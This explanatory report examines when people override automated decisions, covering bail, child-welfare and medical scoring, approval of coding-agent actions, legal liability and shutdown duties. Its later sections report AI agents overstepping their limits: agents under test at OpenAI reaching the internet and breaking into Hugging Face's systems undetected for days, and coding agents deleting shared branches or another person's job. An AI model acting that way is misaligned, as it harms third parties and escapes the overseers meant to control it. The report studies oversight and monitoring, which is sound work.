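These judges generally decided from the report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes, so they knew little that was not on paper. A judge who questions the defendant and listens to lawyers might make better overrides, but she would also have more irrelevant details to distract her.

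### A trial in which the score did worse

Dane County, Wisconsin, tested a different risk score, the Public Safety Assessment, in a randomized trial from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The court commissioner, who acts as the judge, saw the scores and a recommendation in a random half of bail hearings and saw neither in the rest.

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) found that decisions moved modestly toward the recommendations. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of new crime, commissioners released 45% without requiring money when they saw the score and 58% when they did not. But the share of cases with new crime hardly changed, at 28% with the score and 27% without. Missed court dates, days in jail and racial fairness did not change significantly either.

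Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 cases from the trial. Commissioners who saw the software's recommendation departed from it in 24% of cases. Those who did not see it made a different decision from the software in 30% of cases. The 76% agreement rate among commissioners who saw the recommendation therefore overstates its influence, because they would have agreed with the software 70% of the time anyway.

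Randomization also let the researchers measure changes in accuracy without knowing how each detained person would have behaved. Suppose each half of a trial has 1,000 defendants. Without the score, judges release 700 people, of whom 100 commit crimes. With it, they release 680, of whom 90 commit crimes. Because random assignment made the two groups similar, the score has led judges to hold about 10 more people who would have committed crimes and 10 more who wouldn't have, so the number of errors is unchanged. In the actual trial, Ben-Michael and colleagues also found no significant change in the commissioners' errors.

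They then estimated that the software, deciding alone, would have made more errors than the commissioners, mainly by requiring cash bail from people who would have behaved well without it. Llama 3, a language model given the same facts about each defendant, was also too harsh.

Ben-Michael and colleagues measured something different from Angelova and colleagues, so their findings may not conflict. The Dane County software recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while commissioners who did not see its advice imposed it in 25%. Ben-Michael and colleagues counted this strictness against the software. Angelova and colleagues removed the effect of strictness by comparing judges and software at the same release rate. Some of the Dane County software's errors might therefore disappear if officials raised the score at which it recommends bail, without anyone having to override it.

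The software may also have been a poor guide to risk in Dane County, where people with high scores missed court only slightly more often than people with low ones. Danser and colleagues suggest another reason the trial had so little effect. They estimate that bail changes the behaviour of only about 5% of defendants. If so, even perfect overrides would have prevented few crimes.

The trial's modest effect on decisions seems typical. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews studies of pretrial and sentencing decisions and concludes that AI advice has so far had at most modest effects on them.

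### Kentucky judges and race

In 2011 Kentucky passed a law recommending that judges release defendants with low or moderate risk scores without money bail. Judges could override the recommendation but had to give a reason, according to *Are Algorithms Increasing Bias?*, an article in the Kentucky Law Journal. In the months before the law, about 90% of cases had low or moderate scores, but judges released only 32% of those defendants without money bail. If judges had followed the new recommendations, they would have released far more defendants without money bail.

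Megan Stevenson, a law professor, studied more than a million Kentucky cases and found only a small increase in releases that shrank as judges returned to their old habits, according to the American Judges Association's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2017). More than half of the initial effect had disappeared by early 2016, The Intercept (2020) reports. Missed court dates and crimes by released defendants also increased, so some of the judges' overrides may have prevented harm. But these increases do not show that judges overrode the right recommendations, because releasing more people usually leads to more misconduct even if every release is reasonable.

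The economist Alex Albright compared defendants whose risk scores were just below the cutoff for the recommendation with those just above it. For the first group, the law increased releases without money bail by 50%, according to McKay, or by 30–40% in another version of Albright's paper. Kentucky judges already saw the risk categories before the law, so Albright thinks the recommendation itself changed their behaviour. The legislature would now share the blame if a judge released someone who then committed a crime.

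Judges were more likely to override these lenient recommendations for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same score. An early version of Albright's paper also found that judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often, according to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020). The recommendations therefore widened the racial gap in release without money bail.

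Stevenson found no effect on racial disparities once she accounted for different trends across the state's regions. Both findings can be true because she measured who stayed in jail, and some defendants who have to pay bail do pay it and are released. Her adjustment may also have removed some of the gap that came from differences between counties.

In the mid-Atlantic city, the less accurate judges said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race than the more accurate judges did. This counts against one possible explanation for a racial difference in overrides, that judges knew something relevant that the score left out.

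### Call workers who saw the wrong score

Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, take calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide which ones to investigate. In August 2016 the county began showing them a score from 1 to 20 for each family, based on how likely a child was to be removed from home or be the subject of another call. If the score for removal was 18 or higher, the software flagged the case, and a worker who didn't want to investigate needed a supervisor's approval.

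The county later discovered that a glitch had made some database searches wrongly return zeros, so the software had calculated some scores from false information. De-Arteaga and colleagues worked out the correct scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. Most of the scores shown were correct or close, but some were far off. Nobody could ethically have shown workers false scores on purpose, so the glitch was a rare chance to see how they responded to wrong ones.

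When the software showed a score between 11 and 15 that should have been higher, workers investigated almost 60% of the cases, compared with about 30% of the other cases with scores in that range. The investigations suggest that they chose well, since more than half of the underestimated cases they investigated led the county to provide services to the family, compared with 15% of the others. However, nobody visited the families whose calls the workers had turned down, so their outcomes are unknown.

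Workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all flagged cases and 57% of those that the software should not have flagged. So they overrode 43% of the wrong flags and fewer than 34% of the right ones, which is only slightly better than chance.

Besides the score, the workers had the caller's account and could look up the family's history in the county's records, which were correct even when the score was not. They had also learned to make these decisions before the score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether workers hired later would do as well, much as Bainbridge worried about operators who had never run a plant by hand.

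The software showed only the score, not the facts behind it. If it had shown those facts, workers might have spotted the false zeros, or they might have trusted the summary and stopped opening the records.

Workers investigated cases that deserved a flag at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even if it was more than 12 points too low. It isn't clear that they noticed anything wrong with the scores, because workers who relied mainly on the call and the records rather than the score would have produced a similar pattern. But they did not ignore the software completely. After it arrived, they investigated 71% of the cases that deserved a flag, up from 58% before. The study is therefore stronger evidence for having people form their own view of a case than for their ability to detect faulty software.

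Like the call workers, judges in Maryland corrected errors in one direction better than in the other, according to a study that De-Arteaga and colleagues cite. Human mistakes had led to wrong sentencing recommendations. Judges tended to discount the mistakenly harsh ones, but were more likely to go along with mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences.

### When overrides improve decisions

Employers face the missing-outcome problem too, because they never see how rejected applicants would have performed. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li, in which hiring managers who more often overrode recommendations made worse hires. Some of those overrides may still have been right, but the managers' judgement didn't improve hiring overall.

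The evidence from medicine is more mixed. Angelova and colleagues describe research on atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, which found that differences between patients did not justify most of doctors' departures from treatment guidelines. But another study found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other people, perhaps because they know more. In a third study, an algorithm's predictions made radiologists more accurate only when the radiologists also received contextual information.

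These results suggest that people override well when they have relevant information that the software lacks, like the doctor whose patient refuses blood transfusions. A judge who notices an out-of-state address also has information the algorithm doesn't use, but relying on it makes his decision worse.

Feedback helps people learn which facts matter, as it may have helped the London police officers who tested face recognition. A bail judge gets feedback only on the people she releases, so she may learn very little from years of experience about when to override a recommendation to release.

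Overrides are also more likely to help in the kinds of cases the software handles badly. Suppose an operator overrides 43% of wrong outputs, as the Allegheny workers did with the wrong flags, and 30% of right ones. He will reduce the number of errors only if the software is wrong more than 41% of the time. An agency should hesitate to use software that is wrong that often, but even good software may be that unreliable in a few unusual cases, and the operator can help if he saves his overrides for those.

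*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis of experiments, found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. When the AI is better, people should usually override it less, and when the person is better, they should override it more. A combination that does worse than the AI alone can still do better than a person alone, and the comparison with a person alone is more useful where the law requires a person to decide.

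The power to override may also make people more willing to use an algorithm. People often stop relying on an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, but De-Arteaga and colleagues cite experiments in which people were less reluctant when they had some control over its output. They knowingly accepted less accurate results in exchange for that control. Suppose software is right 80% of the time and a manager is right 60% of the time. If her overrides reduce the software's accuracy to 75%, they do harm, but the company is still better off than if she refused to use it. This argument doesn't apply where staff have to use the software.

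### Overrides for reasons other than accuracy

Researchers can call an override wrong in the bail studies because the judges had a narrow legal goal of releasing most people while limiting misconduct. At sentencing, judges may also consider how much the person is to blame. Young offenders often get high risk scores because young people reoffend more, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for mercy. A judge who gives a 19-year-old a lighter sentence than the software suggests may still agree with its prediction. A child-welfare worker may also reasonably decide not to investigate a high-scoring call because a colleague has just investigated the family.

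People who agree on the facts can still disagree about whether an override was right, because they weigh the possible errors differently. In the Dane County trial, the commissioners did better than the software at preventing violent crime if an unnecessary cash bail is at least 0.35 times as bad as failing to require bail from someone who then commits a violent crime. For anyone who considers the second error more than about three times as bad as the first, the data can't show which did better.

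A court can check whether judges show mercy evenly, even though it can't calculate the correct amount. If judges override lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same scores, as judges in Kentucky did, the court should ask them why.

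## Do people supervising AI agents step in?

People who supervise AI agents approve nearly everything the agents ask to do. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests. This could be good judgement, since most of those requests are probably harmless, but about 86% of paid testers also approved a clearly dangerous command when Anthropic showed them one.

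### A long series of small decisions

A caseworker reviewing a fraud score makes one decision about one output. A developer may give an agent a single instruction, such as to fix a bug, and the agent reads files, edits code, runs tests and sends data over the network, sometimes for most of an hour. She can approve each action (in the loop) or let the agent work and interrupt if something looks wrong (on the loop), and she can switch between the two in the same day.

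Many harmful actions look like ordinary work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples adapted from the company's log of incidents. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work on the code), and the agent began deleting the shared copies, though she may have meant only those on her own computer. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to a colleague. To catch these errors, the user has to compare the command with what she meant, which takes longer than checking whether it looks dangerous.

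Steps that are acceptable individually can also be harmful together. Suppose an agent copies customer records into a test folder to reproduce a bug, and an hour later shares the folder with a contractor who needs the test results. A developer could sensibly approve either step on its own. To notice that the contractor would get access to customer records, she has to remember the first step when she approves the second, perhaps after 40 other approvals.

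### What a 97% approval rate leaves out

Anthropic's earlier post gave the approval rate as 93%. Neither figure shows how many dangerous requests users let through.

Users reject far more of the plans, in which the agent sets out what it intends to do before starting, turning down 39% of them. Plans are fewer and easier to understand than commands, so users may read them more carefully. But users may also reject a sound plan because they prefer a different approach, while they have little reason to reject a command that lists files.

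The approval rate also covers only the requests that users still see. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and many of them were broad enough to let almost anything through. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Users therefore rejected less than 3% of all the agent's actions.

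### A test with dangerous commands

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what it described as a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers didn't know that approving it had no effect. Anthropic also ran the same commands through auto mode, in which software checks the agent's actions and blocks the risky ones.

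The testers caught 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, and the software caught 937, or 89%. The published totals imply this breakdown:

| | Tester rejected | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Software blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Software allowed | 6 | 110 |

If every command had needed approval from both the software and the tester, the catch rate would have risen only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The share of the commands that testers caught also fell, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. This looks like the alert fatigue that doctors develop with drug warnings, although the testers who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest all along.

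Anthropic was testing its own product and used the results to justify making auto mode the default. The test also put people at a disadvantage, because the testers worked in a practice environment where they had no database of their own to lose, and they knew less about the project than its usual developer would. That knowledge matters because a user knows what she has agreed to, and the software can get this wrong. In an earlier evaluation, it missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions at Anthropic. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the software had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic warned that auto mode was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

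Data from real sessions also favour auto mode, but less conclusively. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. An AI model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

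If the software blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user about each action. Users then get the cases that the automation could not settle, as Bainbridge's plant operators did. A user who rarely sees a request may read it more carefully than one who is reading her fiftieth, but the test did not measure this.

### What experienced users do differently

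Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares new and experienced users of Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was above 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.

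Experienced users who stop approving each step may have become complacent, but Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, in which they watch and step in when needed. The rise in interruptions is evidence against simple complacency, since people who had stopped paying attention should interrupt less.

However, many interruptions were not about catching errors. In 32%, users supplied missing technical information or corrected the agent. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more input. The averages don't show whether the people who stopped approving actions are the ones who interrupt more. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* plays down the increase, saying that experienced users "don't intervene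 much more often".

Fewer interventions can be a good sign, because an agent that makes fewer mistakes needs less correction. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

Watching also gets harder as agents work for longer. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, which is easy to watch. But the longest turns, about one in 1,000, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, which exceeds Bainbridge's half-hour limit for sustained attention.

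Among companies that build their own agents on Anthropic's models, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper limits, because the model that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

Anthropic concludes that lawmakers should not require people to approve every action. The company benefits when agents work without interruption, but its experiment supports the claim that routine approvals catch little. The experiment doesn't show that people who watch and interrupt catch more, because Anthropic gives no catch rate for them.

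Comparable data from other AI companies are scarce. *AI Agent Autonomy* (jellyfishresearch) combined usage records with measures of programmers' output, but those records also came from Claude Code. Results from coding may not carry over to other work, since a lawyer, for example, can't test a contract the way a programmer can test code by running it.

### Checking before and after the work

Interviews with developers suggest that many neither approve each step an agent takes nor watch it work. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. Twelve used agents daily, and 12 worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. The developers rarely monitored an agent while it worked, and most never looked at its reasoning unprompted.

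Instead, they did much of their checking before the agent started. They wrote standing instructions, listed things it must never delete, worked out a plan with it and broke large jobs into small ones. This fits the high rejection rate for plans in Anthropic's data. They checked early partly because correcting an agent midway often failed. One developer said that giving the agent the right context didn't correct it, so he had to stop it, rewrite his instructions and start again.

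Most of the remaining checking came afterwards, when developers reviewed the finished code. They found this harder than reviewing their own work because there was so much of it and they hadn't written it. If they asked the agent to fix something, it might change other parts too, so they had to review everything again. Dhanorkar and colleagues found four shortcuts that developers used to cope:

- They checked the agent's plan and assumed that it had followed the plan.
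- They treated code that passed its tests as correct.
- They skimmed summaries and changes for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know.

The last shortcut is the riskiest, because people rely on it when they are least able to spot a mistake. One developer released a feature written in a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He had reviewed every line, and the lines "looked legit". Tests are a better safeguard, but only if they cover the right things. Some developers had the agent write the tests too.

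Dhanorkar and colleagues conclude that quick scans let subtle errors through, especially in long tasks, but they did not measure how many. They regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. A quick look may well be enough for a prototype that nobody will rely on. Some developers were much stricter with important code, and one read and approved every line because his colleagues depended on him to know how the code worked.

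These developers mostly gave their agents small tasks, which finished before there was much to watch. Reviewing the result works only if the developer can undo what the agent did. She can discard bad code but can't recall an email or restore a database that has no backup. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of actions by agents built on its models were irreversible, so a company could reserve step-by-step approval for those.

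### How long OpenAI took to notice its agents

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In August, OpenAI published a technical report that shows how long its staff took to respond.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents under test reached the open internet |
| 5 July | Staff noticed unusual activity on an internal system and opened a security incident |
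| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had attacked it |
| 19 July | An alert warned OpenAI of other unusual activity on its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI found evidence linking its agents to the attack and began containing them |
| 23 July | Staff reported that they had shut down all work using the main model's family |
| 29 July | Staff shut down one more version that they had since found |

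OpenAI's agents gained administrative access to parts of Hugging Face's systems in less than 13 hours, but OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to connect it with them. According to Metz and Stone's *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, an internal team had noticed the agents' internet access in May. The company acknowledged that early signals could have led to a faster response. *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, a Reuters story published in The Straits Times before the report, had described a delay of about a week. OpenAI said the story contained inaccuracies but did not identify them.

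OpenAI's staff had the authority to stop the agents and began doing so within hours of understanding the problem. Finishing took another nine days, partly because they had to find every version of the model still running.

OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring software flags worrying behaviour. For the most severe alerts, staff are supposed to pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Pausing when unsure is sensible for a test that can restart later. OpenAI is also building a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers, much as a train brakes when its driver doesn't respond.

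OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but it made this estimate after it knew what to look for. By November, monitoring covered all internal uses of its frontier models with software tools, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

### Legal duties to shut a model down

California nearly required AI companies to be able to stop their models. SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a company would have needed the ability to "promptly enact a full shutdown" and a written description of when it would do so. The shutdown would have had to cover training, the model itself and any modified versions under the company's control, but not copies that other people had downloaded and were running. The company would also have had to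 consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure, because hospitals or power companies might depend on the model.

Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected mainly that it selected models by size and cost and ignored whether people used them in risky settings. The shutdown duty might have shortened the search for running versions in July 2026, since a company has to know where every version is running to be able to stop them all. It would have done less to shorten the nine days before OpenAI made the connection, because the bill set no deadline for noticing a problem.

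SB 53, the law that California adopted instead, has been in force since January 2026 and contains no shutdown requirement. It requires large AI companies to publish their safety policies and to report certain serious incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them, so the deadline is later if a company is slow to notice an incident.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires a stop button for high-risk systems, but not for general-purpose models as such. The Act lets the European Commission ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. However, a recall takes a model off the market, and the main model in the Hugging Face attack had never been released there. OpenAI's 30-minute targets cover models like that one, but they are company policy that OpenAI can change at any time.

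## Who is blamed when the person does not step in?

When an operator fails to override a system that then hurts someone, a court can hold the operator, the company behind the system, or both responsible. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that the operator tends to get the blame. The title compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator has limited control over the automated system but absorbs the blame for its failure, which protects the technology's reputation.

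One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and they stalled the aircraft. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion, although Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them. She adds that regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take control, so when a handover goes wrong, the pilot is the only part of the system that can officially have failed.

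Elish expects moral crumple zones to form mainly in the first days after a highly publicized accident, and she does not claim that operators are always blamed. In the 1980s, a software error that technicians could not see caused a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, to give patients massive overdoses. By the time the public heard about it, months of inquiries had pointed to the manufacturer. Elish is writing about public perceptions of blame, so her argument leaves open whether courts make the same mistake.

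### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was at the wheel, and her job was to watch the road and take over if necessary. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last six seconds before the crash.

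| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Had not yet detected Herzberg | Looked down |
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Kept changing its classification between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognized that a collision was imminent and suppressed braking for one second | Looking down |
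| About 1 | Still suppressing braking | Looked up |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Handed over control | Began to steer |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks. The one-second delay was meant to prevent violent braking on false alarms, and the car gave no warning during that second. The car also would not brake hard just to make an unavoidable crash less severe, and Uber relied on the operator to do that.

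The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. Drivers in the takeover experiments described earlier needed about 2.7 seconds on average, so an attentive operator would probably have prevented the crash.

Vasquez had been looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds. Her streaming account was playing a television show throughout the trip. Her lawyers later said that the show was on a phone on the passenger seat and that she was looking at work messages on another phone, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

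The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause, but it also found that Uber's poor safety culture had contributed. Three of the company's decisions stand out:

- Uber switched off Volvo's own emergency braking whenever its software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, the factory system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the speed of impact to below 10 mph in the others.
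- About five months before the crash, Uber went from two operators in each car to one, which let it run more cars.
- Supervisors rarely looked at the recordings from the cameras that filmed operators. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's.

Prosecutors charged Vasquez but not Uber. Polk (2019), a county attorney who took over the charging decision because the local office had previously worked with Uber, found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company but gave no reasons in her letter. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber settled with Herzberg's family. The local office charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment. Her lawyer asked for six months of unsupervised probation, arguing that Uber should share the blame for putting her in the car alone. The prosecutor replied that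 she had "one job and one job only". The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Elish's concept only partly fits this case. Vasquez had more control than the Air France pilots had once they were confused, because all she had to do was look up, so blaming her was not a mistake. But she had no say over the braking software or the number of operators, and nobody who had a say was charged. It may be harder to prove a crime by a company than by someone who wasn't watching the road. Without Polk's reasons, outsiders can't tell whether that is why nobody else was charged.

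### A jury divides the blame

A civil jury can divide responsibility, whereas a criminal court has to convict a defendant or acquit. A federal jury in Miami did divide it in *Benavides v. Tesla* in August 2025. In April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on when he bent down to look for a dropped phone. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

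The jury found the driver, McGee, 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) lists Tesla's damages as $19.5 million for Benavides' estate, $23.1 million for Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages. The first two sums are Tesla's 33% share of the compensation, which implies total compensation of about $129 million. The punitive damages are meant to punish Tesla's own conduct, and they bring the amount it owes to about $243 million even though the jury mostly blamed McGee.

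Tesla has argued that McGee's foot was on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot. If so, he had taken over part of the driving without deciding to, and was apparently still relying on the car to handle what was ahead. The plaintiffs say he was misled about how safe Autopilot was (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). If they are right, the manufacturer is partly responsible for the driver's misplaced trust, a kind of responsibility that Elish thinks people overlook.

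The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The appeal was still pending in November, when Tesla again blamed the driver's recklessness and denied that the car was defective (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would reduce the punitive damages to about $128 million.

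Manufacturers object that the $243 million crash verdict against Tesla punishes carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving (Kang, 2026, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*). But a driver's recklessness doesn't rule out a fault in the car's design or marketing, and Tesla could foresee that some drivers would stop watching. The stronger objection is that the punitive damages are nearly five times Tesla's share of the compensation.

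### Immunity while the car is driving

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is meant to settle this question in advance. It calls the person who could take over the "user-in-charge". This person cannot be prosecuted for how a government-authorized self-driving car drives while it is driving itself, for example if it speeds or runs a red light. A company is responsible for the driving, and regulators can fine it or suspend its authorization. The user-in-charge still has other duties, such as making sure the car is insured.

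The user loses her immunity if the car issues a "transition demand", the Act's name for a takeover request, and she does not take control before a set period ends. The period must be long enough for her to get ready. As under UN Regulation 157, the car has to keep driving in the meantime and deal safely with a user who does not respond. She is responsible for answering a clear request, but not for noticing the software's mistakes.

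Under a British law from 2018, people injured by a self-driving car don't need to prove that its user was at fault. The car's insurer pays them and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

The Act would not have protected Vasquez or McGee. A car counts as self-driving only if nobody has to monitor it, and both were supposed to be watching the road. For driver assistance like Autopilot, the Act instead makes it an offence to market a car in a way likely to confuse people about whether it can drive itself.

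The immunity is not yet in force. The government aims to implement the full scheme in the second half of 2027.

### How jurors judge doctors who override

Doctors who use decision support have no such immunity. If a patient sues, an American jury may have to decide whether the doctor should have followed the software. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave a representative sample of American adults a story about a doctor whose patient was harmed. The software recommended either standard or unusual treatment, and the doctor either accepted or rejected its advice. Participants then judged whether the doctor had acted reasonably.

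When the software recommended standard treatment, participants judged doctors who accepted the advice more favourably than doctors who rejected it. When it recommended unusual treatment, doctors who rejected the advice and provided standard care gained no similar advantage. Participants seem to have given doctors credit both for providing standard care and for following the software, so doctors who rejected unusual advice would have received credit only for the standard care.

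Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, asked people about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Participants were more likely to hold the radiologist liable if the radiologist had overridden a correct warning from the software than if the software had missed the problem too, even though the patient suffered the same harm in both cases. Telling participants how often the software was wrong made them more lenient, so a defendant has good reason to tell the jury the software's error rate.

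Both studies used short written stories. Real jurors hear expert witnesses and discuss the case with each other, and many malpractice claims settle before a trial. Neither study shows that doctors change their decisions because of how jurors might react.

### Why a cautious operator might accept

Suppose the operator thinks there is a probability p that an output is wrong. Let A be the penalty she expects for accepting a wrong output, and R the penalty for rejecting a right one. Accepting has an expected cost of pA, and rejecting has an expected cost of (1 − p)R. If she cares only about penalties, she will reject the output when

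p > R / (A + R)

If the penalties for accepting a wrong output and rejecting a right one are equal, the operator rejects whenever she thinks the output is more likely wrong than right. If the penalty for rejecting a right output is three times as large, she rejects only when she is more than 75% sure the output is wrong. In 100 cases where she is 70% sure, she will accept every output and let through about 70 errors, whereas rejecting them all would have caused about 30. The threefold penalty is invented, but any extra penalty for rejecting right outputs would lead her to accept some that she thinks are probably wrong.

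This effect compounds the effect of rare errors. The benefits caseworker described earlier needed evidence 19 times as likely to appear when the output is wrong as when it is right. The threefold penalty would raise that threshold to 57 times.

A radiologist who ignores a correct warning from the software risks a lawsuit over a missed cancer, while one who follows a false warning usually causes only an unnecessary test. Fear of liability therefore encourages radiologists to accept the software's warnings. It also encourages them to override an all-clear when they see something suspicious themselves, because ordering another test is again less likely to get them sued.

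Lawmakers could make the incentive worse by protecting operators only when they follow the software. Operators would still face the same consequences for wrongly overriding it, so they would need to be even surer before doing so. California's vetoed AB 2575 would have avoided this problem in its employment rules by protecting workers from retaliation whether they followed or overrode the software. Separately, it would have stopped developers from using a failure to override as a defence.

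### Would operators take less care without liability?

Those who want to keep operators liable argue that people are more careful when they have to answer for their mistakes. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found some support for this in another of their flight-simulator experiments. Students who knew they would have to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors than other students. But having to explain yourself right after a flight is different from facing a small chance of a lawsuit years later.

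Studies of real liability rules differ on whether limiting liability leads to more harm. Cohen and Dehejia (2004) found that traffic deaths rose in American states as a result of limiting drivers' liability for accidents through no-fault insurance. Frakes and Gruber (2019) studied military hospitals, where active-duty patients could not sue over negligent care. They found suggestive evidence that doctors spent about 5% less on treating these patients in hospital, with no measurable harm to the patients' health. Doctors may have other reasons to be careful that matter less to ordinary drivers, such as professional pride and the risk of losing their licence. Neither study involved people overseeing automated systems, so both are only indirect evidence about operators.

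Uber could fire its operators for using a phone while driving, so they already had a strong personal reason to pay attention. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators using a phone, fired nine and retrained the rest. Vasquez may well have known the rule, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings, so she had little reason to expect to be caught.

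## What makes intervention more likely, and how could a regulator test it?

People catch more of a system's errors if they form their own view of a case before seeing the output, or if they know they will have to answer for their accuracy. Forming a view first takes up time that the employer hoped to save, and the effect of accountability depends on what the employer rewards. Simpler measures, such as displaying an explanation, have sometimes made people more likely to accept wrong outputs. A regulator can test whether a measure works in a particular office by placing known errors among real cases and counting how many the staff catch.

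### Twelve mistaken assumptions

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) monitors how EU institutions use personal data. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists twelve assumptions that lead organizations to expect too much of human oversight. They fall into three groups:

- About the technology: the system will operate only in the conditions its designers expected, and it will hand unusual cases to a person.
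- About people and technology together: automation does not influence human judgement; a decision is not automated if a person supervises it; operators have the authority to decide; they have the means to override; people and machines work better in combination; explanations improve oversight; and oversight can make up for a system's faults.
- About people: operators know what to do, are able to do it, and have the right intentions.

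Each false assumption on the list calls for a different remedy. For example, the clerks in Polish job centres who rarely changed the software's profiles had too much work and too little training. The EDPS adds that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. Teaching clerks under those managers to spot errors would have achieved little until the managers allowed overrides.

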